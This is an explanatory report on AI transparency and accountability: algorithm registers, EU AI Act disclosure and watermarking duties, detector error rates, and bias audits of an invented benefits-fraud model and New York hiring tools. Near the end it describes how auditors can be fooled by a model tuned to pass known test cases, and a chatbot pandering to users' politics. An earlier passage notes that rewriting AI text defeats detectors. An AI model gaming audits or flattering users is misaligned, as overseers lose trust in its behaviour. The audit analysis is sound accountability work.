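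The Dutch national register opened in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of a risk model. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published *Focus on AI in central government*. It had asked 70 public bodies which AI systems they used, and they reported 433, only about 5% of which were in the register. Many of the 433 were experiments, which are less urgent to list, and the register has grown since. But the public bodies reported these systems to the auditor, so ignorance doesn't explain most of the missing entries.

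The United Kingdom's equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that government bodies fill in and publish. Each record has a short description for the public and a longer one for specialists. The government introduced the standard in 2021. In February 2024, it announced that the standard would become mandatory for central departments, through policy rather than law.

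Progress was slow. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that the government had published nine records, while the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had counted at least 55 automated tools in public authorities. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that 33 records had been published by January 2025. The charity's count can't show exactly how many records were missing, because it included tools outside the mandatory scheme, such as those used by local councils. It is also probably too low, since outsiders can count only the tools they hear about.

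One of the tools in the news that month closely resembled the fraud model. The Department for Work and Pensions used machine learning to flag suspicious claims for advance payments of the benefit Universal Credit. According to The Guardian, the department's own analysis had found that the tool selected people unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of this because the Public Law Project obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request.

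A fuller register would help campaigners and journalists more than the tenant, because they know what to look for and can compare entries across offices. The tenant would first have to suspect that an algorithm was involved, and then find the right entry among hundreds. Registers therefore work best alongside individual notices, and the office could easily link to its entry in every decision letter.

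### Do organisations disclose their use of AI?

Article 50 has applied for only four months, so the better evidence on compliance comes from elsewhere. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI in that year's American midterm elections. More than 70% of them carried no disclosure of this, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

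Some of the campaigns behind those videos broke no rule, because state laws differ and some of the videos only used AI in place of stock footage. The true share without a label may be higher than 70%, because researchers can find labeled AI videos more easily than unlabeled ones.

Newspapers seem to disclose even less. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Jenna Russell and colleagues ran detection software on 186,000 articles from American newspapers and estimated that AI had written at least part of about 9% of them. They then read 100 of the flagged articles, and only five disclosed the use of AI. The software may have flagged some articles wrongly, but that could hardly explain why so few disclosed it. Under the EU's rules, many of the other 95 would need no label, provided an editor had really checked them.

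Organisations have reasons not to disclose that they use AI, and one is the risk of losing sales. *Machines vs. Humans* (Xueming Luo and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received a sales call from either a person or a voice bot. The bot sold as well as skilled employees when it didn't identify itself, but purchases fell by about 80% when it said at the start of the call that it was a bot. Customers who knew were more curt and thought the bot less knowledgeable, although it was the same bot.

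Disclosure can also damage a person's reputation. In 13 experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI for a task, and even less if someone else revealed it. Anyone who expects to be caught is therefore better off disclosing. Enforcement is important because an organisation that doubts it will be caught has an incentive to hold off on disclosing.

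### Do labels change what people believe?

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) tested how AI labels affect nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. It was similar for true and false headlines, so the label didn't make people better at spotting falsehoods. Readers seemed to assume that AI had written the whole article with no human involved.

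Labels did even less against persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, tested about 1,600 Americans, who read an AI-written argument for a policy. Some were told that an AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The argument shifted opinions by about ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though most people believed the one they saw. An argument can be good whoever wrote it, so this isn't necessarily a failure, but a legislator who wants to limit mass persuasion by AI shouldn't expect much from labels.

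The force of a recording, unlike that of an argument, depends on its being real. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Warnings reduced the video's influence but didn't remove it, and some viewers who accepted that it was fake still relied on it when they judged the person's guilt.

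Labels may also make people trust unlabeled content more. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. They tested fact-checkers' warnings, not AI labels, so the effect may not carry over. If it does, partial compliance could mislead voters who have learned to expect labels, because they may trust unlabeled campaign videos too much when most AI-made ones carry no label.

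None of these experiments tested a notice like the one the tenant would get. Its purpose is to let her act, for instance by asking for an explanation or correcting an address, rather than to change how much she believes a message. The experiments are therefore weak grounds for dismissing such notices. A fairer test would count how many recipients challenged a mistake.

### What the benefits office must tell the tenant

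The table lists what the tenant must be told in five situations. The GDPR entries reflect its general duty to tell people what their data is for when collecting it. Countries may restrict this duty in order to protect fraud investigations.

| Situation | What she must learn now | What changes once the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| She opens the website's chatbot | That it is an AI system, at the start | Nothing |
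| She reads an AI-written page about new housing rules | That AI wrote it, unless someone reviewed it and takes responsibility | Nothing |
| A caseworker sends her an email that AI drafted and the caseworker reviewed | Nothing about the AI | Nothing |
| The model flags her claim and a caseworker decides | That the office uses her data to check for fraud, but not necessarily that it uses a model | The office must tell her that a high-risk system is involved |
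| The model stops her payment automatically | That the office makes automated decisions, how they work in outline, and what they could mean for her | The office must add the notice about the high-risk system |

The row about the flagged claim, where a caseworker decides, describes the most likely case in an office that takes human oversight seriously, and the one in which the tenant currently learns least. She could ask the office for her data under the GDPR, which might reveal the score, but she would first need to suspect that there was something to find.

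The future notice may disappoint her too. Article 26(11) covers everyone who is subject to the system, and the model scores all 10,000 claims a month, not just the 500 it flags. The office could probably comply by printing a sentence on the claim form:

> We use an AI system to help choose which housing claims to check for fraud. If a decision based on its output seriously affects you, you can ask us to explain it.

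All 10,000 claimants would receive the same sentence, most of them months before anything happened. The 350 people flagged by mistake would still not learn that they had been flagged, and the article doesn't expressly require the office to tell them at that point.

The office could do better by sending a second notice when it contacts a tenant about her claim or delays a payment. This would mean at most 500 letters a month, and each could list the data that led to the flag. The main objection, that a warning might help a cheat hide evidence, is a good reason to wait until the caseworker has made the checks that depend on surprise, such as comparing the claim with an employer's records. Once the tenant's rent is late, she already knows something is wrong, and the letter would give her a chance to correct it.

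## Can AI use be detected when nobody discloses it?

If the office never sends that letter, the tenant has to find evidence of AI herself. She has some chance of finding it if AI produced something she can see, such as a picture or the wording of an email, but much less if AI only influenced a decision about her.

There are three technical ways to check whether AI made a piece of content. The company behind an AI tool can attach a signed record to each file the tool produces. It can also hide a pattern, called a watermark, in the content itself. If it has done neither, anyone can run the content through a detector, a program that estimates whether AI made it.

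| Route | Who must cooperate | What ordinary copying and editing do |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | The tool's maker, and every program and website that later handles the file | A screenshot or a careless upload removes the record |
| Watermark | The tool's maker, who must also let people check for it | Copying leaves it intact, but rewriting weakens it |
| Detector | Nobody | Light polishing with AI can trigger it, and heavier rewriting can defeat it |

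### Signed records

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the date of a photograph. An image generator can add a note that AI made the picture and sign the note with a secret digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed it and whether the file has changed since. The main standard for this is C2PA, developed by a coalition of technology and media companies.

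A valid signature is good evidence of where a file came from, but a missing one means very little. A screenshot creates a new file without the note, and many websites strip metadata from uploaded pictures. Text loses its metadata when someone copies it from a document into an email. Someone who wants to deceive people can also delete the note, which takes no skill.

### Counting words for a watermark

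A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the content. In a picture, it can be tiny changes to the pixels. In text, it is usually a slight preference for certain words.

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from several plausible candidates. In a simple scheme, the generator uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half and favours one half. Readers don't notice, because "quick" often does as well as "fast". Someone with the key can count how many of a text's T words fall in the favoured half and compute a score:

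z = (count − T/2) / √(T/4)

An unmarked text of T words should contain about T/2 favoured words. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays from T/2 by chance. If 130 of 200 words are favoured, the count is 30 above the expected 100, so z is 30 divided by √50, or about 4.2. Only about one unmarked text in 75,000 would score that high by chance. Checkers often require a score above 4 before they call a text watermarked.

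The table shows what happens to this invented text if it is shorter or if someone rewrites it.

| Text | Favoured words | z |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unedited | 130 | 4.2 |
| 60 words, unedited | 39 | 2.3 |
| 200 words, half of them replaced | 115 | 2.1 |
| 800 words, half of them replaced | 460 | 4.2 |

The 60-word text has the same share of favoured words as the original, 65%, but about one unmarked text in 70 would reach that share by chance. In the rewritten text, 65 of the 100 surviving words are favoured, but only about 50 of the 100 new ones are. The checker would then need four times as much text to be equally sure. Rewriting can weaken the evidence even more in real schemes, because the list of favoured words often changes with every word and depends on the word before. Replacing one word can therefore spoil the evidence from the next one too.

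John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced this kind of scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). In 2024 Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text, a related method it had tested on about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot. These papers showed that a company could mark text on a large scale without making it noticeably worse. Recent research has focused on what happens when people rewrite the marked text.

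Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026), in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, had language models rewrite watermarked passages up to eight times. With each checker set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written passages, the standard counting method detected 42% of the watermarked passages after one rewrite and 24% after eight. Their own checker looks for stretches where the watermark has survived and measures how stable it remains when a model rewrites the text again. It detected 84% after one rewrite and 64% after eight.

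That is a large improvement, but even the better checker missed about one passage in six after a single rewrite. All the methods did worse on shorter texts, and Mansouri and colleagues tested only English prose. Repeated rewriting does have a drawback, because the meaning had drifted noticeably from the original by the eighth version.

Other researchers are trying to improve the watermark itself. *SAMark* (2026) is one of several schemes that mark whole sentences by their meaning instead of single words, so that a paraphrase is less likely to erase the pattern. Some text leaves little room for a watermark. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) tested watermarks that a model adds by rewriting existing text, and found that they worked for open-ended prose but less well for computer code, where a changed word can break the program. A benefits letter full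 of fixed legal phrases might pose a similar problem.

Watermark detection works only if the generator adds a watermark. Someone who runs a published model on their own computer can usually leave it out. A company's checker also detects only the marks it was built to find, so a negative result doesn't rule out AI use.

### What a detector's flag is worth

Commercial detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram can check text that hasn't been marked as AI-generated, because they look for stylistic patterns that distinguish AI writing from human writing. How far to trust them depends on their error rates and on how common AI writing is among the texts they check.

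In an invented example, an organisation checks 1,000 letters, 50 of them written by AI. Its detector catches 90% of the AI-written letters and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | AI-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 45 | 19 | 64 |

The organisation would accuse 64 writers, 19 of them falsely. Even with a 2% error rate, three in ten accusations would be wrong because humans wrote far more of the letters than AI did. If AI had written 500 of the letters, the same detector would accuse 460 people, only ten of them falsely.

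The best current detectors wrongly flag less than 2% of purely human writing. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran two of them on applications to an American master's programme, including three years of applications from before ChatGPT could have been used to write them. Any flag on those older essays was almost certainly a mistake. GPTZero flagged 0.8% of the older applicants and Pangram 0.3%, counting anyone with at least one flagged essay out of five. With a rate of 0.3%, the organisation in the example would make about three false accusations instead of 19.

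Those figures depend on what counts as a flag. Pangram also has a "mixed" label for text it attributes partly to AI. When Isley and colleagues also counted that label as a flag, Pangram flagged 6% to 12% of the older applicants, depending on the year. A university that treated "mixed" as proof of cheating would have accused many people who had never used a chatbot.

People are much less reliable than the software. Five of the programme's admissions officers judged up to 100 essays each. GPTZero's results matched their judgments for only 68% of the essays they thought AI had probably written. One officer gave almost every essay the same rating.

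Small tests can make detectors look better than they are. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. But a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none in a sample of 200.

Detectors also disagree with each other. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, the newspaper study described earlier, Jenna Russell and colleagues compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles. The two products gave different answers on 118 articles, and in 108 of those cases Pangram attributed the article to AI and GPTZero to a person. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Pangram first of seven detectors and GPTZero second. A third product, Originality.ai, caught more AI writing but also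 wrongly flagged more human writing, so the share of AI text caught is not enough to choose a detector by.

The hardest texts to classify are those that a person wrote and AI then tidied up. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. The detectors flagged none of the originals, but after AI had lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The results for Arabic are similar. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), Originality.ai flagged 88% of human-written articles that two of the models tested had lightly polished.

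Whether these flags are mistakes depends on the rule the organisation wants to enforce. If it bans all use of AI, they are correct. But if a tenant writes her own appeal in her second language and asks a chatbot to fix the grammar, an official who takes the flag to mean that AI wrote the appeal would be wrong.

People who want to hide their use of AI can do so fairly easily. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* also tested "humanization", or rewriting AI text to resemble a person's. Afterwards, the detectors caught fewer than 4% of the AI rewrites. A detector may therefore flag the tenant who corrected her grammar and miss someone who set out to deceive. It is reasonable to ask a writer about her drafts because of a detector's result, but the result is poor grounds for punishing her.

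### What EU law requires of providers

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output, whether audio, images, video or text, in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-made. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The July amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December, so the duty has covered them for only a few days.

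The European Commission exempts standard editing from marking, including grammar correction, minor polishing and translation. Summaries and substantial rewrites need a mark, but computer code doesn't, even if it contains comments in ordinary language. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026), providers don't have to go back and mark anything they generated before 2 August.

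The Act doesn't prescribe a technique. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other providers must persuade the authorities that their own methods are good enough.

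The Code is based on the premise that no single technique is good enough, so providers must normally use both signed metadata and a watermark for images, audio, video and formatted documents such as PDFs. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, says that C2PA is the only technology that meets the Code's description of signed metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words).

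Providers must also offer a way to check for their marks, generally free of charge. Together, the marks and the checker should still work after common changes such as compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing and translation, as far as technically feasible. Providers must try to preserve any metadata already on a file that someone feeds into their system. They may add a detector for content that has lost its marks, but the drafters left this optional because such detectors were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the law's requirements.

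Knowing which checker to use is a practical difficulty. IPTC notes that fact-checkers currently have to upload a picture to each AI company's system in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark checkers work together. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), lists ways to do this, including a shared checker and a readable "signpost" in the content that identifies the right checker.

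It is too early to know how well the marks will work. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that no common benchmarks exist yet, so providers will at first test their marks with their own methods. Faegre Drinker adds that robust ways of marking text are still limited.

The Code would probably not help the tenant find out whether AI wrote the office's letter. If a caseworker pasted AI-written paragraphs into a template and edited them, any metadata would be lost and the edits would weaken the watermark. The tenant might not be able to check for a watermark anyway. Because text watermarks are less reliable, the Code lets providers restrict the tools that detect them to verified experts, such as authorities, journalists and researchers. This protects people from accusations based on weak evidence, but the tenant would then have to persuade one of those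 experts to check the letter.

### A score leaves no mark

Even if a checker proved that AI had written every word of the letter, the claimant still would not know why the office picked her claim. It is just as likely that a caseworker wrote the letter herself after a model flagged the claim, in which case the text would contain no evidence of AI use.

Article 50(2) doesn't cover this gap. The European Commission's guidelines exclude systems that only select or rank existing content, and outputs that consist of a short sequence of numbers. A fraud score of 0.45 is such a sequence. Even if the office's software marked the score, the tenant would never see the mark, because the score stays in the office's database.

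She therefore needs evidence about how the office works. The best evidence is the office's logs, which record when the model scored her claim and what the caseworker did next, but the office holds them. Outsiders have to make the office disclose what it knows, hear from someone inside, or infer from the office's decisions that the system exists.

Under the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them, and the organisation normally has a month to reply. The tenant should ask specifically for any score, flag or risk category, and ask whether the office made an automated decision. The office may be able to withhold some of this to protect a fraud investigation. Its answer may also be incomplete, and she would have trouble noticing what was missing.

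Drivers for Uber used such requests after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this. But in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions. The drivers needed years of litigation and the support of a union and a campaign group to succeed, and a tenant with late rent is unlikely to have such support.

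Information can also come out against an organisation's wishes. In February 2020, news broke that someone had stolen the client list of Clearview AI, a company that sells facial recognition software to the police. Canada's federal police, who had told the privacy commissioner that they weren't using the software, then admitted that they were. They said they had used it only in a limited way, mainly to identify child victims of sexual exploitation. In *Police Use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the Way Forward* (2021), the commissioner reported that only about 6% of the searches appeared to serve that purpose, and that the police couldn't account for about 85% of them.

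A regulator can't rely on a theft, but staff who know about a hidden system can report it. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. That might not yet protect a caseworker at the benefits office, because the office's duty to tell tenants about the fraud model doesn't start until December 2027. Until then, keeping quiet about the model may not breach the Act, though it could breach data protection law.

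### Paired applications

The remaining method requires no inside information. A tester submits two applications that differ in one detail and compares the results.

An American job applicant exposed a hidden filter at iTutorGroup, a company that hired tutors to teach English online, by applying twice. The company rejected her first application but offered her an interview when she reapplied with the same details and a more recent date of birth. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sued the company. The agency alleged that iTutorGroup's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that more than 200 qualified applicants were rejected as a result. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000.

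The filter may have been a simple rule about age, which many people wouldn't call AI. Two applications also couldn't prove that a computer was responsible, since a prejudiced recruiter could have produced the same results. But they gave the agency a reason to investigate, and it could then demand records. Timing can provide another clue. In a lawsuit over Workday's hiring software, the applicant Derek Mobley says he received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

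Paired applications would be much harder to use on the fraud model. The iTutorGroup filter apparently rejected everyone over a certain age, so one pair was enough to expose it. The fraud model flags only 5% of claims. If a recent change of address doubled that to 10%, testers who submitted 100 pairs of claims would expect about five flags without the change and ten with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. They would need about 1,000 pairs, with roughly 50 flags against 100, to be confident the difference was real.

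They would also have to submit false benefit claims, which is normally a crime. An auditor with access to the model could run the same 1,000 pairs in seconds without submitting any claims.

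## What does an audit check, and can auditors see enough?

An auditor could run 1,000 pairs of claims through the fraud model to measure how much more often it flags people who have moved. She would also need a rule for how large a difference the office may tolerate, and someone would have to act on her conclusion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines auditing as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria set in advance. A complete audit has five parts.

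| Part | In an audit of the fraud model | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "The model treats groups of tenants alike" | The auditor has nothing definite to confirm or refute |
| Standard | The model flags no group more than 1.25 times as often as another | The office can call any result a pass |
| Evidence | A month of scores, with each tenant's group | The auditor has to take the office's word |
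| Independent judge | Someone who loses nothing if the model fails | The person who bought the model approves it |
| Consequence | The office must fix the model or stop using it | The office files the report and carries on |

A charter that promises "regular audits" may supply only some of these. The CJEU's charter, for example, has no outside auditor.

### Who does the checking

The benefits office's own audit team can open any file and question any member of staff. But it answers to the director who bought the model, and she may keep its report to herself. An internal audit therefore works well for finding faults early but does little to reassure a tenant.

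An outside auditor hired by the office has a reputation to protect, but her contract determines what she may examine, and a client who dislikes her findings can choose someone else next year. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, so legislators have put them under supervision. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and bars an auditor from checking the same platform for more than ten years in a row, as Cen and Alur note.

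A regulator doesn't depend on the office for money, and it can demand records and impose penalties. But it has many organisations to watch and may not look at this one until somebody complains. Researchers and journalists can investigate without being invited and publish what they find. However, they usually have to work from outputs alone, so they can easily misjudge the cause of a result, as Rudin thinks ProPublica did when it concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

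### Records that must exist beforehand

These auditors can examine only what someone has recorded. From December 2027, Article 12 of the AI Act will require listed high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and to keep it up to date. The documentation covers the system's purpose and design, the training data, and how the provider tested the model, including test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years.

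The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include, for example, who verified each match. For a fraud model, the software company largely decides which events to record, as long as the logs help people spot risks and monitor the system.

Suppose the tenant complains in October about a flag from March. The office may have deleted the logs. Even if it kept them, the software company may have updated the model in June, so an auditor who reran the claim would learn only how the office would treat it now. To reconstruct the decision, she needs the version number of the model that produced the score, a copy of that version, and the tenant's data as it was in March.

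She also needs the test data the company used before release, or she can't check the accuracy the company advertised. The company must keep that data out of later training, because a model that has learned from the test claims will do better on them than on new ones. But keeping thousands of tenants' records for years would be hard to reconcile with data minimisation, so a small, locked sample may be the best compromise.

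Article 74 of the EU AI Act lets authorities get the documentation and the data used for training and testing. They can also demand the source code if they need it to assess the system and other methods have proved insufficient. The Act gives tenants and independent researchers no such right.

### When the provider may assess itself

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, someone must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, including public benefits, the provider does this itself. The software company would check its own procedures and documentation and sign a declaration that the fraud model complies, with no outside review required.

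The main exception is biometrics. A provider of a listed biometric system may assess the system itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are still largely missing, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise a *notified body*, an independent organisation approved by a member state, must assess it. AI in regulated products follows the product's own assessment procedure, which for many medical devices also involves a notified body.

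The legislators wrote in the Act's preamble that they wanted to limit outside assessment at first because professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with risks of this kind. That is a fair reason for a delay, but it means a model that can cut off someone's rent money gets less outside scrutiny before release than many medical devices do.

### Auditing the fraud model for bias

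Suppose an auditor examines one month's results from the invented fraud model to find out whether it treats two groups of tenants differently.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Flagged | 240 (4%) | 260 (6.5%) |
| Not flagged | 5,760 (96%) | 3,740 (93.5%) |

She might use the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb that American federal agencies apply to hiring. If an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group, the agencies generally treat this as evidence that the selection method disadvantages the first group.

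Unlike job applicants, who want to be selected, people here want to avoid being flagged, so the auditor must decide which rate to compare. If she compares the shares of people who were not flagged, the ratio is 93.5 / 96, or 0.97, and the model passes easily. If she compares the shares who were flagged, the ratio is 4 / 6.5, or 0.62, and it fails.

Both calculations are correct, but the first is almost impossible to fail when flags are rare. A model that flagged 4% of group A and 20% of group B would still score 80 / 96, or 0.83. Comparing flags is better here because being flagged is what harms people. The office should also have to choose its measure before anyone sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose one it passes.

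The auditor must then consider whether the gap could be due to chance. Write p for the share of a group's claims that the model flags, and n for the number of claims she examines from that group:

z = (p_B − p_A) / √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ]

With all 10,000 claims, z is about 5.4. If the model flagged both groups at the same rate, a gap this large would occur less than once in ten million months. If the office let her see only 200 claims from each group, and the model had flagged eight in one group and 13 in the other, the percentages would be the same as before, but z would be only about 1.1. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

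Auditors usually want a z of about 2 before they call a difference significant. She would need about 1,250 claims from each group to have a four-in-five chance of reaching that. With 200 from each, she would probably report "no significant difference", which the office could present as a clean result even though the 400 files are also compatible with a gap of almost seven percentage points.

Cen and Alur compare this kind of test to a trial. The auditor starts from a presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it has the burden of proof. If the model is presumed fair, the small sample is not enough to overturn that presumption, but it would also not be enough if the office had to prove that the gap was small. Whoever writes the audit rules should therefore decide who has the burden of proof, because this can decide the result when there is little data.

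Even when a gap is certainly real, the model may still be fair. For example, wrongly paid claims may be more common in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly paid claims | 96 of 6,000 (1.6%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |
| Wrongly paid claims that the model finds | 72 of 96 (75%) | 78 of 104 (75%) |
| Flags that are right | 72 of 240 (30%) | 78 of 260 (30%) |
| Valid claims flagged by mistake | 168 of 5,904 (2.8%) | 182 of 3,896 (4.7%) |

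The model finds the same share of wrongly paid claims in both groups, and its flags are right equally often. But a tenant in group B with a valid claim is about 1.6 times as likely to be flagged as one in group A. Whenever wrongly paid claims are more common in one group, an imperfect model can't make all three percentages equal, so someone has to decide which matters most.

The auditor couldn't work any of this out from the flags. She would need the results of the investigations and of checks on a random sample of unflagged claims. She should also ask whether the office used to investigate group B more often, since that alone could make that group's claims look worse.

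### New York's hiring audits

New York City has required a simpler version of this calculation since July 2023. Local Law 144 covers certain software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

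The audit compares how the tool treats men and women, and how it treats different racial and ethnic groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's *impact ratio* is their rate divided by the men's, or 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which is the minimum under the four-fifths rule.

But Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to satisfy the four-fifths rule or any other threshold. Under this law, an employer whose tool scores 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply. The idea is that job seekers will avoid employers with bad results and that employers will want to avoid embarrassment.

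That depends on people being able to find the results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

The others didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover them, because it applies only if the tool's score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules other conclusions. Each employer judges this itself, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can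 count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the rest should have.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers with bad results may not have published them. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit can make sense for an employer, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published audit could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

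Missing data can also hide a problem. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published by November 2024 and found that many tools could fail the four-fifths rule once applicants of unknown sex or race were included. In their example of 100 men and 100 women, suppose the tool also rejected 20 people who hadn't stated their sex. If all 20 were women, the women's rate would fall from 40 of 100 to 40 of 120, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for a company that built software for these audits, also list data reliability among the law's problems in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025).

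In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review that called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. The department had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a summary of the review that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished.

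The department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They expect stricter enforcement, though their firm sells these audits and would benefit from it. Some employers gave up the tools in response to the law, even before anyone enforced it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. Applicants gain from this only if the recruiters who replace the software are fairer, and the law doesn't require audits of recruiters.

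### What each level of access can establish

Most New York employers lease their hiring software, and Wright and colleagues point out that neither they nor their auditors can usually see the supplier's training data or how its system works. An auditor of the fraud model could easily be in the same position. What she can establish depends on which of three kinds of access she gets.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What she can establish | What she may still miss |
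|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (*black-box*) | Submit any case and see the result | That a particular fault exists, and how one changed detail affects the result | Faults she didn't think to test for, and their causes |
| Internals (*white-box*) | Study the model's calculations and train it further | What information the model uses, and some abilities that ordinary tests don't bring out | Why the developer built it that way, and how customers use it |
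| Training data and company records (*outside-the-box*) | Read the data, code, internal test results and plans for use | Where a fault came from, and whether the developer knew | How the model handles new cases, unless she can also run it |

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to submit cases of their choice to the model. If a fraud model flags one claim and clears another that differs only in the address, the model is clearly responsible for the difference. Past decisions are weaker evidence of the model's behavior because a caseworker may have influenced them. Such access also doesn't reveal the supplier's trade secrets, costs relatively little, and lets an auditor repeat the same tests after every update.

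Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that when the stakes are high, auditors need more than the ability to query a system and see its outputs. An AI system can receive so many possible inputs that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of them, so failing to find a fault doesn't prove that there is none. A developer that knows the test cases can also adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

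Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. She can compare its answers to users who call themselves liberal or conservative, but only on the questions she thinks to ask. With access to the model's internals, she could also check whether its calculations distinguish the two kinds of user. If they didn't, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot won't pander in this way. Casper and colleagues concede that methods of examining internals are imperfect.

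Company records can reveal things that testing would not. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found hateful and sexual material, including images of child abuse, that others had overlooked. Internal test results would show an auditor whether the developer knew about a fault before releasing the model.

The two papers disagree less than Casper and colleagues' title suggests, because Cen and Alur accept that testing outputs can't reveal what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. The papers differ mainly over how much more access auditors should normally get. Auditors of the fraud model could answer most questions about bias by submitting test claims and examining the investigation results. I would not rely on a list of test questions alone to audit a general-purpose model, because it can do so many things.

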